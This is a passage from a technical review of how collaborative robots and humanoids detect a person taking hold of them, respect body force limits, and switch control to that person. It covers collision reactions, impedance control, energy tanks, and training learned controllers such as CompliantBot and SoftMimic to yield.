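- 100 are takeovers, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
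- 9,900 are something else, and it flags 5 per cent of those, or 495.

Of the 590 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 16 per cent. A robot that handed over its task at every alarm would usually be responding to an accidental contact, such as a table edge or a passing elbow. Based on the readings of the four newcomers in the 2021 study, only about 3 per cent of the alarms would be correct if whole contacts had the same error rates as single readings.

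Waiting half a second helps more than a slightly better classifier would. Suppose that nine in ten of the other contacts end within that time, while takeovers continue. That leaves 100 takeovers and 990 other contacts. The same classifier flags 95 of the takeovers and about 50 of the other contacts, so 66 per cent of its alarms are correct. If a camera with the same error rates also had to confirm a hand on the arm, the share would rise to 97 per cent, provided that the camera's errors were unrelated to the force classifier's.

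Running the same classifier repeatedly on the same contact helps less than this arithmetic suggests. If a heavy jug has shifted the force estimate, the tenth reading is wrong for the same reason as the first. Repetition can still show how much the classifier's output varies. *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) describes an earlier contact detector whose designers estimated its uncertainty from a series of successive predictions.

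A person holding the arm should not have to wait while the robot works out whether the contact is a takeover, so the robot should soften at once and hand over fully only if the contact persists. Softening for a false alarm delays the task only briefly, whereas handing over would leave the work undone and let whatever is pressing on the arm steer it. Softening first also helps when the classifier misses a takeover, because the person can still hold the arm away from the table even if its task has not changed.

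*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned motion controller can be soft without waiting for a classifier. The humanoid yields at the shoulder, elbow and wrist under a force limit the user can set for each task, such as 5 N for a handshake. A softened arm must still support its own weight and its load.

### How much force a body can take

The half-second wait is safe only if the arm presses gently in the meantime. The usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share space with workers. It limits both the total force on a body region and the peak pressure, since a sharp edge concentrates force. A robot pressing on the back of a hand with 140 newtons (N) through half a square centimetre exerts a pressure of 280 N/cm². The force is just within the limit for hands, but the pressure is well above the 190 to 200 N/cm² allowed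 on the back of the hand.

The table gives the limits as DGUV prints them. Lasting contact includes clamping. Brief contact means a free impact, which the standard defines as lasting less than half a second. Where a region has several measuring points, the pressure column gives the range.

| Body region | Pressure, lasting (N/cm²) | Force, lasting (N) | Force, brief (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | no higher limit |
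| Face | 110 | 65 | no higher limit |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 300 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 420 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 360 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 300 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 320 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 260 |

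The pressure limits also double for brief contact, except at the head and face. DGUV wants system designers to rule out all contact with the head, and contact with the eyes or larynx must never occur.

These values only roughly mark where injury begins. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people and mark the onset of pain. DGUV used the third quartile, so about three-quarters of the measured thresholds were at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injury. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, call the limits preliminary and object that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. Given DGUV's account, that objection is fair for the force limits but too broad for the pressure limits. They propose replacement limits from studies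 of more than 100 people and warn that test instruments need new stiffness values to match.

According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot installations, keeps the old limits unchanged. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that power and force limiting is now a binding part of the standard, while the annex with the table of limits is informative. The 2025 text also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. The standard does not cover a restaurant humanoid, because it excludes household products and service robots that the public can reach (ISO, 2025).

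The collision model converts a force limit into a speed limit. The energy of the impact, ½mv², goes into compressing the tissue, which stores F²/2k at force F. Setting these equal gives

v = F / √(m × k)

For the 4 kg arm and the free 0.6 kg hand, with a force limit of 280 N for brief contact, the maximum allowed speed is 1.4 metres per second. If the hand lies on a table, it cannot recoil, so the arm's full 4 kg counts and the speed limit drops to 0.5 metres per second. If contact lasts, the force must then fall below 140 N. The formula also ignores any force the motors may still be applying. Zanella and colleagues warn that the standard's formula can underestimate the risk to a clamped person.

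### What the arm should do after an accident

Lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich list four ways a robot can react to a detected collision: stop, float, retreat in the direction of the force, or slow down and reverse along its path. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) tested such strategies in collisions between a lightweight arm and people, and found that they can contribute significantly to safety. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, who work on robot reflexes, write that collision detection is well established in industry but that reactions there have not gone beyond basic stopping.

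Stopping is predictable and suits a bump in free space, but it is the wrong response when someone's hand is under the gripper. If the arm stops with its target position still set 5 cm below the hand and a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre, it keeps pressing with 150 N, which is above the limit for lasting contact. If it locks its brakes instead, the person cannot move it. DGUV therefore requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of the standard, has separate clauses on preventing trapping and on moving a robot without drive power.

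A floating arm cancels its own weight and otherwise applies no force, so a trapped person can push it away against little more than gearbox friction. But floating does not brake the arm, so it keeps coasting if it was moving fast. The arm can also sink if the controller has the wrong payload. If it is holding a one-kilogram jug that the controller does not account for, the jug pulls it down with a force of about 10 N, possibly onto the hand it was supposed to free.

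Retreat ends a contact quickly, but the arm may hit someone on the other side. It also works poorly when a person is holding the arm deliberately, since it can jerk the arm about in their grip. The estimated force can also point the wrong way. A hand caught between two of the robot's links pushes on both, and an estimator that assumes a single contact combines the two forces into one.

Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied how to tell a collision from a clamping on a robot whose three legs jointly move a platform. One network did this with 80 per cent accuracy. After a collision, the platform retreated along the estimated force. After a clamping, another network identified the clamping leg, and the platform also rotated to open that leg's joint. All the test contacts ended in less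 than 130 milliseconds. At speeds of up to 0.4 metres per second, retreating kept the force to 70 N, which is half the limit for lasting contact with a hand but slightly above the limit for a face.

Classification has not become much more reliable since. *SafePR* (2025), also on parallel robots, reports that its networks correctly labelled 80 per cent of clampings and 85 per cent of collisions in postures outside their training data. At that rate, one clamping in five would get the reaction meant for a collision.

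Reversing moves the robot back along a path that was clear a moment ago. It often frees a hand that the robot has pinned, and it needs no estimate of the force's direction. It fails if a person has since stepped into that space, or if the robot was standing still when somebody ran into it, because there is no movement to undo. Reversing can also undo the task unsafely, for instance by swinging a full pan back over the person who has just moved aside. A walking robot can't simply reverse a step, because its momentum carries it forwards.

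If a robot cannot yet distinguish a person gripping its arm from a person clamped by it, the safest response for both cases is to stop advancing, reduce its stiffness and let the outside force move the arm. This gives a trapped person room and does not resist someone who is trying to take over.

### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

When a bolted-down arm loses power, mechanical brakes hold its joints. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* notes that ISO 10218-1, the 2025 standard for the robots themselves, requires the arm to stay in a safe position after a power failure and addresses the risks from gravity and stored energy.

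A two-legged robot has no such resting state. It uses its motors to balance, constantly shifting the pressure under its feet or taking a step, and without power its knees and hips fold. Brakes on every joint would hold it rigid, but it would still tip over as soon as its centre of mass passed the edge of its feet.

The fall takes about as long as recognising a deliberate hold. While the lean θ beyond the balance point is small, it grows according to θ̈ = (g/h)θ, where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the centre of mass. For a rigid robot with h = 0.9 m, starting at rest with a lean of 2 degrees, the solution is

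θ(t) = 2° × cosh(t / 0.30 s)

The lean reaches 20 degrees after 0.9 seconds. By then, a person who was holding the wrist has little time left to get clear.

A falling humanoid releases far more energy than an arm collision. Neura's humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so a 0.8 m drop of its centre of mass releases about 630 joules. The chest limit for brief contact is 280 N, which corresponds to 1.6 joules stored in the tissue if DGUV's stiffness value is used. Most of the fall's energy would go into the floor and the robot, but the chest would reach the limit if it absorbed one four-hundredth of the total.

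A stop command for a humanoid therefore has to end the task and make the arms less stiff, but keep the legs powered until the robot can crouch or sit down. A safe stop then depends on the battery, the joint sensors and the motion controller, any of which may be the reason somebody wanted to stop the robot. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and lists control that copes with hardware failures and falls among the recent trends, while standards lag behind. The ISO panel examining what happens when humanoids lose stability expects to publish its standard by mid-2028, according to Mint.

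## Switching priority from the task to the person

Task control drives a robot's arm towards its goal, while interaction control sets how the arm moves in response to outside force. A robot that softens when someone grips its arm, and hands over the task if they keep hold, has to shift the balance from the first to the second. This shift, called priority switching, can be abrupt or gradual. A conventional arm controller can do much of it by changing a few numbers in one equation.

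### A mass, a damper and a spring

M ẍ + D ẋ + K (x − x_ref) = F

Here x is the position of the robot's hand, x_ref is the position the task requires, and F is the force a person applies. One dot stands for speed and two for acceleration. A robot that follows this equation moves like a weight M attached to a spring and a damper.

A person holding the arm can feel each term. The mass makes the arm slow to start and stop. The damping D resists motion in proportion to speed, so it exerts no force when the arm is still. The spring, with stiffness K, pulls the robot's hand towards x_ref whenever it is anywhere else.

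Engineers produce this behaviour in two ways. In impedance control, the controller measures how far the robot's hand is from its target and how fast it is moving, calculates the force that the imaginary spring and damper would exert, and commands the motors to exert it. In admittance control, the controller measures the person's push, calculates how far the imaginary weight would move, and shifts the position target there. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes impedance control as putting the spring in the torque command and admittance control as putting it in the position target. *Impedance Control via Generalized Output Regulation* (2026) traces impedance control to a seminal paper by Hogan and notes that admittance control was in use as "position-based impedance control" before it got its present name.

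The choice between impedance and admittance control affects what happens when somebody grabs the arm. An arm under impedance control yields wherever the person pushes and needs no force measurement, although the person may also have to overcome the arm's real mass and gearbox friction. Admittance control works on a stiff arm that accepts only position commands, but the arm then yields only to forces it can measure. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) points out that without force or torque readings at the joints, only the hand is compliant, so the forearm stays rigid when someone grabs it.

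Either controller can run beneath a learned policy. Most policies output only positions, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, so the softness usually has to come from the controller. The policy in *Residual Compliant Policy* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It outputs target poses and chooses a stiff or soft setting for the admittance controller. It learned when to soften from demonstrations in which the operator changed the setting with a button. The tasks were pushing and flipping objects, and the researchers left out continuous adjustment of stiffness partly because no human partner would be pushing back.

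### Ten newtons with and without the spring

Take M = 4 kg, D = 30 N·s/m and K = 50 N/m, and suppose that a person pushes the hand with a steady 10 N. The hand comes to rest where the spring balances the push, at 10 / 50 = 0.2 m from its target. With these values, it gets there without overshooting:

x(t) = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−2.5t))²

It has moved 10 cm after half a second and 18 cm after 1.2 seconds. When the person lets go, the spring brings it back just as quickly.

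If K is zero, nothing pulls the hand back, so it speeds up until the damping balances the push, at 10 / 30 = 0.33 metres per second. If the person pushes for one second, the hand travels 29 cm, coasts another 4 cm after they let go, and stays there. *Compliance while resisting* (2025) leaves out the spring because its purpose in admittance control is to pull the hand to a set position, and a person guiding the arm wants to choose the position.

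While the spring is active, the robot yields only briefly. A person can hold it away from the cup but cannot leave it there. Removing the spring lets the person take over and decide where the hand ends up. The task-level policy must also stop, or its next target will pull the arm away as soon as the stiffness returns.

### Rules for dividing control

The simplest rule is a hard switch, which gives the person full control above a certain force and the robot full control below it. Even this can be slow in ordinary software. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), changing controllers took about 210 milliseconds in ros2_control, a widely used open-source framework. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 10 cm in that time. A controller with several built-in modes switched in 1.8 milliseconds, and an improved version switched in 0.01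 milliseconds.

The alternative is to mix the two commands:

motion = α × policy's action + (1 − α) × person's action

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested three ways of choosing α with a pretrained VLA. People steered a Franka arm with a gamepad instead of touching it, so the results bear on how to divide control and not on how to sense a hand. When the gamepad was idle, the policy had full control. When somebody used it, the takeover rule set α to 0 and the equal-blending rule set it to 0.5. The cosine rule made α depend on the angle θ between the two commanded motions:

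α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The policy's command gets 99.8 per cent of the weight when it points the same way as the person's, half when the two are at right angles, and 0.2 per cent when they point in opposite directions. The person's command gets the rest.

Fourteen people tried the rules in simulation and 13 of them on the real arm, with two tasks in each setting. The workload scores come from a questionnaire with a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better.

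| Control | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

In simulation, equal blending did no better than a person alone, probably because one task required a long movement against the policy. Equal blending averages the two commands, so if the person and the policy command equal and opposite motions, they cancel and the arm stops. To move the arm against the policy, the person has to command a larger motion than the policy does.

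The cosine rule solves that problem but creates others. When the two commands are 60 degrees apart, the policy still has 95 per cent of the weight. The rule also ignores the size of the commands, so a person who wants the arm to continue in the same direction but more slowly has almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which the policy tries to pass an obstacle on one side, the person steers at right angles to the policy's command, and the mixture may drive the arm into the obstacle. Their workaround is for the person to steer directly against the policy. Users can learn this with practice, but somebody who grabs an unfamiliar robot in a restaurant won't know to do it.

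Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm, and six of the 13 users ranked it first there. The statistical tests compared each rule only with a person working alone, so the order among the three rules is uncertain. The researchers also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience controlling robots. Shared control made him faster, but he preferred to do all the steering himself.

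In *SAPS*, when the user opens or closes the gripper on the real arm, the policy cannot reverse that choice for five seconds. A user who opens the gripper to free a trapped finger therefore has five seconds to pull it out before the policy can close the gripper again.

Other systems set the mixture of human and robot commands by how confident the robot is about the person's goal. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues tested such a system with 12 people who used a gamepad or a haptic device to pick up stationery. Blending was faster than unaided control but did not bring the human and robot commands into closer agreement. When people wavered between objects, agreement was worse than with no help. The researchers then made the arm move more easily towards the goal it had inferred than away from it. Agreement improved, and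 ten of the 12 people preferred this version.

Above a confidence threshold, however, the added force changes from damping to a spring that pulls towards the inferred goal. This is the opposite of what override needs, because the robot would pull hardest when it is confident in the wrong goal. Damping alone can slow a person down but cannot move the arm against them.

A person and a robot can also divide control by direction, without mixing their commands. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that are stiff in directions where the task needs precision and soft in the others, so the person guides the motions that the task leaves free. Suppose a robot wiping a table has a stiffness of 2,000 N/m vertically and 50 N/m along the surface. A 10 N push moves the sponge 20 cm sideways but only 5 mm up or down. This works well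 for a person who wants the robot to wipe a different spot. But a person who wants it to stop wiping would need 200 N to lift the sponge 10 cm, so the robot also needs a rule that can soften the vertical direction.

### LOPAL: fast to give way, slower to take back

Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee (2026), in *LOPAL*, let people correct a Franka arm by pushing it while it carries out a task that it has learned from demonstrations. The controller converts the force at the wrist into a target for the person's authority, h, between 0 and 1. With the published settings and a push that does not twist the hand, the formula is approximately

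h_target = ½ × [1 + tanh(0.69 × (force in newtons − 8))]

The arm's stiffness is then (1 − h) × 2,500 N/m. The table shows the results for a steady push and a fixed arm target.

| Push | Authority | Stiffness | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 0.02 | 2,460 N/m | 2 mm |
| 8 N | 0.50 | 1,250 N/m | 6 mm |
| 10 N | 0.94 | 150 N/m | 7 cm |
| 13 N | 0.999 | 2.5 N/m | practically free |

So the arm ignores a light touch and releases within a range of a few newtons. To avoid a sudden change, the controller moves the authority only a fraction r of the way towards its target at each update:

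new h = old h + r × (h_target − old h)

While the force is rising, each update closes a fraction of 0.03 of the gap between the person's authority and its target, h_target. Otherwise the fraction is 0.002 + 0.02 × (1 − h_target)², which is small when the person is still pushing hard and larger when they are not. Assuming 150 updates a second, the frequency in LOPAL's list of settings, a fraction of 0.03 closes half the gap in 0.15 seconds. If the grip slackens from 13 N to 10 N, the authority takes about 2.2 seconds to fall halfway to its new target. If the person lets go, it halves in 0.2 seconds.

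The slow decline therefore protects a person whose grip wavers, but not one who lets go to look at the cup. Heidersberger and colleagues added the faster decline so that brief, light contacts would not leave the person in charge. The faster decline makes sense for corrections, after which the robot should carry on. For a takeover, the robot would need to keep yielding after the person lets go of the arm.

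The rule comes from *Shared Autonomy via Variable Impedance Control and Virtual Potential Fields* (Jadav, Heidersberger and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 version uses the fast rate whenever the force corresponds to more authority than the person already has. LOPAL's printed formula uses it only while the force is rising, so a push that jumped to full strength and stayed there would mostly get the slow rate. The 2024 version also compares the wrist sensor's reading with an estimate from the joint torques. A push on the forearm changes the estimate but not the reading, and this mismatch raises the person's authority. In one trial, authority began to rise about 150 milliseconds after a forearm push.

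Both systems also keep the task from running ahead while a person holds the arm. Jadav and colleagues multiply the speed of the reference motion by (1 − h)², so the motion runs at a quarter of its normal speed when the person has half the authority. LOPAL continues from the point on the path closest to the hand.

Eight people used LOPAL to teach the arm to trace a copper pipe with a probe. They put less energy into the arm than when they guided it through the whole task, and rated the work as less physically demanding. But every version with shared control used the same authority rule, so the study does not show whether raising authority fast and lowering it slowly works better than raising and lowering it at the same rate.

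### Flipping, jerks and added energy

A hard switch can flip back and forth because softening the arm changes the force that triggered it. For example, an arm might have a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, drop to 50 N/m when the force exceeds 15 N, and stiffen again when the force falls below 15 N. If a person holds the arm 2 cm from its target, it pushes back with 20 N and so softens. The force then drops to 1 N, so the arm stiffens and the force returns to 20 N. At 50 updates a second, the person feels the arm buzz.

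The standard fix is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds, as in contact detection, but here the gap between them must also be wider than the change in force that the switch causes. Thresholds of 15 and 5 N would still let the controller switch back and forth in this example. A lower threshold of 0.5 N would prevent this in theory, but force estimators often have larger errors than that. Adding a waiting time before the arm stiffens replaces the buzz with a tug about once per waiting period. The person stops feeling the tug only if the controller moves the arm's target to where they are holding the arm before it stiffens.

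Moving the target also prevents a jerk when control returns. If the arm is 20 cm from its target when the stiffness jumps from 50 to 1,000 N/m, the force jumps from 10 to 200 N, above the 140 N limit for lasting contact with a hand. If the target is at the arm's current position, the force is zero when the stiffness rises, and the controller can then move the target gradually back to the task.

Some controllers limit the speed of the change instead. Jiang and colleagues move between their two stiffness settings along a smooth curve, with a capped rate chosen to meet a published stability condition. *Behavior--Realization Separation for Constrained Physical Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) caps how much the commanded force can change per update. In a simulation that switched between impedance and admittance control while running, the largest change in one update was 3.02 N, within the cap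 of 3.6 N. According to the paper, this does not establish stability. Such a cap would spread the jump from 10 to 200 N over 53 updates, which would take only about a twentieth of a second in a loop that runs 1,000 times a second.

Sudden stiffening also adds energy. A spring stretched by a distance d stores ½Kd². At 20 cm, the soft spring holds ½ × 50 × 0.2² = 1 J and the stiff one holds 20 J. The person supplied the first joule by pushing, and the controller adds the other 19 J, which the motors deliver when the arm moves.

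If the person lets go at that moment and the damping stays at 30 N·s/m, the 4 kg arm reaches about 2.3 m/s as it returns. Raising the damping just enough to prevent overshoot reduces this to 1.2 m/s. Under the collision model in the previous section, the same arm's limit was 1.4 m/s against a free hand and 0.5 m/s against a trapped one. Switching back and forth makes the problem worse, because the controller can add energy each time it stiffens a stretched spring.

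Two other changes can have the same effect. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) notes that a robot that is stiff in one direction and soft in another can add energy by rotating the stiff direction, even if the arm does not move. A learned policy could do this whenever its estimate of the task direction changes. The target can also move away while a person holds the arm. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a target moving at 0.1 metres per second, the spring stores 20 J after two seconds. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) notes that energy from a blocked tracking motion can grow without bound.

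### Keeping an account of the energy

Engineers call a controller passive if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in or started with. For a fixed target, the energy E of the arm and its imaginary spring changes at the rate

dE/dt = F ẋ − D ẋ² + ½ (dK/dt)(x − x_ref)²

The first term is the power the person supplies, and the second is the power damping removes. The third is positive whenever the controller stiffens a stretched spring. To stay passive, the controller can stiffen the arm only as fast as damping removes energy.

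This can be very slow. If the arm is 20 cm from its target and moving at 0.1 metres per second, damping removes 0.3 watts and the stiffness can rise by only 15 N/m per second. Going from 50 to 1,000 N/m would then take about a minute, compared with 0.6 seconds at 2 cm from the target and the same speed. If the arm is still, the stiffness can't rise at all. Mühlbauer and colleagues saw this on a real arm, which stayed soft against a hard surface after a command to stiffen and only became stiffer once damping had removed enough energy.

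An energy tank relaxes the rule by letting the controller save energy for later use. The tank is a number in software that rises when damping removes energy and falls when the controller uses energy to stiffen the arm. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) describes a version for a robot guide dog in which the controller cannot raise the stiffness while the tank is below a minimum. In the earlier example, a tank with 5 J available would let the controller raise the stiffness at 20 cm from 50 to at most 300 N/m.

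A tank can also store energy that a person puts in. Guiding the arm at 0.33 metres per second against a damping of 30 N·s/m puts 3.3 watts into the damper. After about six seconds, an uncapped tank would gain 19 J, enough to permit the jump in stiffness it was supposed to prevent. Mühlbauer and colleagues warn that this stored energy could later cause "quite violent and unexpected robot motions". In their tests, even a tank capped at 1 J allowed a fast movement at start-up. Once the tank was nearly empty, the spring switched on and off at high frequency while a person pulled on it.

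Their alternative uses only the power available at each moment and fades the spring in as the person moves the arm. In a test with an impact, stiffening without protection added 1.75 J that nobody had supplied. The tank version added 1.17 J, and the two versions of their method added about 0.016 J. The target also moved away from the blocked arm during the test, stretching the spring. The method does not prevent this kind of build-up because it treats energy from a moving target as legitimate input, like a person's push.

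Choosing the size of the tank is difficult. Zanella and colleagues note that a small tank may run out before the task is finished, while a large one may never restrict the robot, leaving it formally passive but no safer for people. They suggest starting with less energy than could injure a person in an impact. The figures in the previous section put the brief-contact limit for the chest at about 1.6 J in the tissue, far less than the 19 J in this example. The speed of release also matters, so some designs add a valve that limits the power leaving the tank.

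Running out also disrupts the task. In *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026), a tank ran low after about 15 seconds of repeated stiffening, and the arm could no longer reach the stiffness the task required. The paper's own method adjusts the imaginary mass instead and needs no tank. In a polishing task run by Jadav and colleagues, the arm became soft and stopped following its path when the tank reached its lower limit. This is the right way to fail when a person is trying to take over, provided the arm still supports its own weight and whatever it is holding.

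A learned motion controller may have no stiffness setting for an energy tank to limit. CompliantBot, the humanoid training method with fixed joint gains, instead teaches the network to switch priority by changing the reward weights during training. An energy tank can still track the energy passing through the joints by adding up torque multiplied by speed over time. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) does this both while a policy is learning and when it runs. It limits the rate of energy flow as well as the total, because a cap on the total alone does not guarantee passivity.

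## Training a motion controller to yield

A learned motion controller usually has no stiffness setting that engineers could lower when somebody takes hold of the arm. To make it yield, they can change its training, alter the motion that the trained controller follows, or add a conventional force controller.

### Why accurate tracking teaches resistance

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CHIP*, a method for training humanoids with adjustable softness, print a typical tracking reward in full. One term scores the positions of the head and both hands:

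reward = exp(−e² / 0.3²)

Here e² is the average squared distance of the three points from the reference motion, in square metres. A robot exactly on the reference scores 1. If a person holds one of the robot's hands 20 cm away from the reference, e² is 0.04 / 3 and the score drops to 0.86. This loss repeats 50 times a second, at every step, and nothing in an ordinary tracker's reward offsets it. Any response that brings the hand back raises the score, including pushing against the person.

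Training programs also tend to end a trial early when the robot strays far from the reference, so the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned. In *SoftMimic*, Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that successful yielding would normally trigger this cut-off. They also describe stiff tracking as a strong local optimum. A slightly softer policy scores worse, so an algorithm that improves by small steps rarely reaches a good soft one.

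Engineers add random pushes to training so that robots stay upright when something hits them. If the reward stays the same, the pushes also give the policy practice at resisting. During training with pushes, outside forces constantly make joints lag behind their targets, which rarely happens otherwise. The policy can learn to recognise this lag and set the target further against the force.

In the simulation by Li and colleagues from the opening section, push training cut the distance the robot yielded under steady pulls from 9.96 to 6.80 cm. Versions of the controllers saved during training show that both the ordinary and the push-trained controller yielded less as training went on.

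Other groups train with pushes to make a robot stiff. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) compares two controllers that differ only in whether they were trained with random forces on the robot's hands. The one trained with these forces held its posture under larger loads, including weights of 5 and 6 kg. In *Compliant GMT*, Parsuram, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Nvidia's SONIC controller extra training with weights and pulls on the robot's hands. When they pulled on both hands with up to 60 N, the body's average position error was 35 cm, compared with 71 cm for the original controller.

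Training with pushes usually stiffens a robot, but not always. On a real G1, Lu and colleagues needed a peak force of 51 N to move the wrist when the controller had been trained with pushes, and 25 N when it had been trained without them. But when they simulated a person pulling free of the robot's hug, the push-trained controller exerted a little over 13 N at the hand and the other more than 20 N. Engineers therefore can't count on pushes alone to soften a robot.

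### How CompliantBot changes the reward

CompliantBot, the method that Li and colleagues developed to teach yielding, also pulls on the robot during training, but with a force that the robot can reduce by moving. When a pull begins, the simulator picks a body part at random from the torso, arms and legs. It attaches an imaginary spring between that part and a nearby point fixed in space:

force = k × distance to the fixed point, up to a maximum

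With k = 50 N/m and a distance of 30 cm, the spring pulls with 15 N. If the robot lets the body part move 20 cm towards the fixed point, the pull drops to 5 N. If the robot moves away, the pull grows until it reaches the cap, which was 50 N in training. The robot could not learn this from a constant push, because the force would stay the same whatever the robot did.

A new reward term pays the policy for keeping the pull low:

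reward = exp(−(|Fx| + |Fy| + |Fz|) / β)

Fx, Fy and Fz are the three components of the force, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as they grow. The policy can lower the force by bending an elbow, turning the torso or taking a step, because the term does not prescribe a posture.

This term alone would conflict with the tracking reward, which still rewards the robot for staying put. CompliantBot therefore reduces the weight of the tracking reward while the spring is pulling. By the published formula, the weight falls to zero when the target force is zero, as it was in the main tests. With a higher target force, the tracking reward keeps part of its weight. In a demonstration on a real robot, a person had to pull harder to stop the robot from walking forward when the target force was higher.

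When the pull ends, the tracking reward returns to full weight. This also affects what the robot does during the pull, because the training algorithm counts future reward. It discounts reward by 1 per cent per step, so a reward two seconds away still counts for about 37 per cent of its value. A robot that fell over while yielding would lose that future reward, which is presumably why the robot keeps its balance and stays within reach of the task even while tracking earns no reward. Some training trials contain no pull, so the policy also trains on the plain task.

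The policy receives the reference motion and the robot's last ten sets of body measurements, which cover 0.2 seconds and include joint positions, speeds and motor effort. Only the critic, a second network that predicts future reward, receives the spring's position and the size of the force. The critic is not used after training, so the finished robot has no force reading for an engineer to check.

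### The 224-scenario test

The main test put each controller through 224 scenarios, which combined two starting points in the motion, seven body parts to pull, eight horizontal directions and two pull strengths. Each trial lasted ten seconds, with the pull starting at two seconds and ending at five. Li and colleagues also ran the released versions of SoftMimic, built by Margolis and colleagues, and GentleHumanoid, built by Lu and colleagues.

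| Controller | Completed, steady pull | Yielding, steady pull | Yielding, 50 N/m spring | Average spring force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 9.96 cm | 0.86 cm | 7.27 N |
| Push-trained | 97.3% | 6.80 cm | 0.39 cm | 7.29 N |
| CompliantBot | 99.8% | 18.75 cm | 9.48 cm | 6.75 N |
| SoftMimic | 90.9% | 21.69 cm | 6.73 cm | 7.27 N |
| GentleHumanoid | 95.3% | 13.42 cm | 3.74 cm | 7.24 N |

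CompliantBot completed about five more trials out of 224 than the ordinary controller. SoftMimic moved further under a steady pull but failed more often. The two outside systems had different training data and force ranges, so the table compares finished systems rather than training methods.

CompliantBot moved 11 times as far as the ordinary controller but reduced the average spring force by only 7 per cent. A likely reason is that the test capped the spring force at a low level. A robot whose motion carried it away from the fixed point would then bear almost the maximum force, whether or not it yielded a little.

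Short pulls of up to 10 N added less than a millimetre to every controller's average tracking error after release. All the controllers recover from such pulls if the robot stays on its feet, so the test is too mild to rank them on recovery. In a separate test with pulls of 50 and 70 N on a walking robot, CompliantBot completed the most trials at both strengths, though it completed fewer at 70 N, a stronger pull than any in its training.

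When a real G1 was walking, a light pull on its wrist raised the arm, and a stronger pull also made the robot step sideways. When the researchers kept the wrist near one spot, the robot turned and walked around its own hand. The researchers demonstrated these behaviors but did not count trials.

Li and colleagues name two limits. The policy does not perceive the scene, so it cannot determine whether yielding will move the robot into a table, or why somebody is pulling. They also did not test carrying, two-handed work or assembly, in which a robot has to maintain some forces while yielding to others. A loaded tray also pulls on the hands, so a policy rewarded for reducing every outside force may learn to let the tray sink. *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes a controller that partly addresses this problem. Each hand maintains a commanded force in one direction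 and yields in the others, so a robot could keep a sponge pressed to a table while a person slides its hand to a different spot.

### Specifying how the robot should yield

CompliantBot leaves the form of the response to the training algorithm. SoftMimic instead gives the policy examples to copy. For a given force on a hand, a spring law sets where the hand should go:

new position = reference position + force / stiffness

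An inverse-kinematics solver then works out the rest of the posture by finding joint angles that put the body in the desired position. It gives the most weight to the pushed hand, followed by the feet and balance, and the least to copying the original pose. About one minute of computing turns a one-minute recording into 40 minutes of examples.

During training, the policy receives the original motion, but the reward compares the robot's movement with the yielding version. To score well, the policy has to infer the force from recent measurements of the robot's body. A policy trained without the examples, using a reward for spring-like behaviour, had about twice the position error at low stiffness.

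An operator can set SoftMimic's stiffness anywhere from 40 to 1,000 N/m while the robot runs. Both bounds follow from measurement errors. Margolis and colleagues wanted the hand to be within 10 cm of its proper place, and their learned force estimator was off by about 4 N on average. At 40 N/m, that error alone moves the target by 10 cm, so a softer setting would miss the requirement. They also wanted the force to be within 10 N, and a position error of 1 cm produces 10 N at 1,000 N/m.

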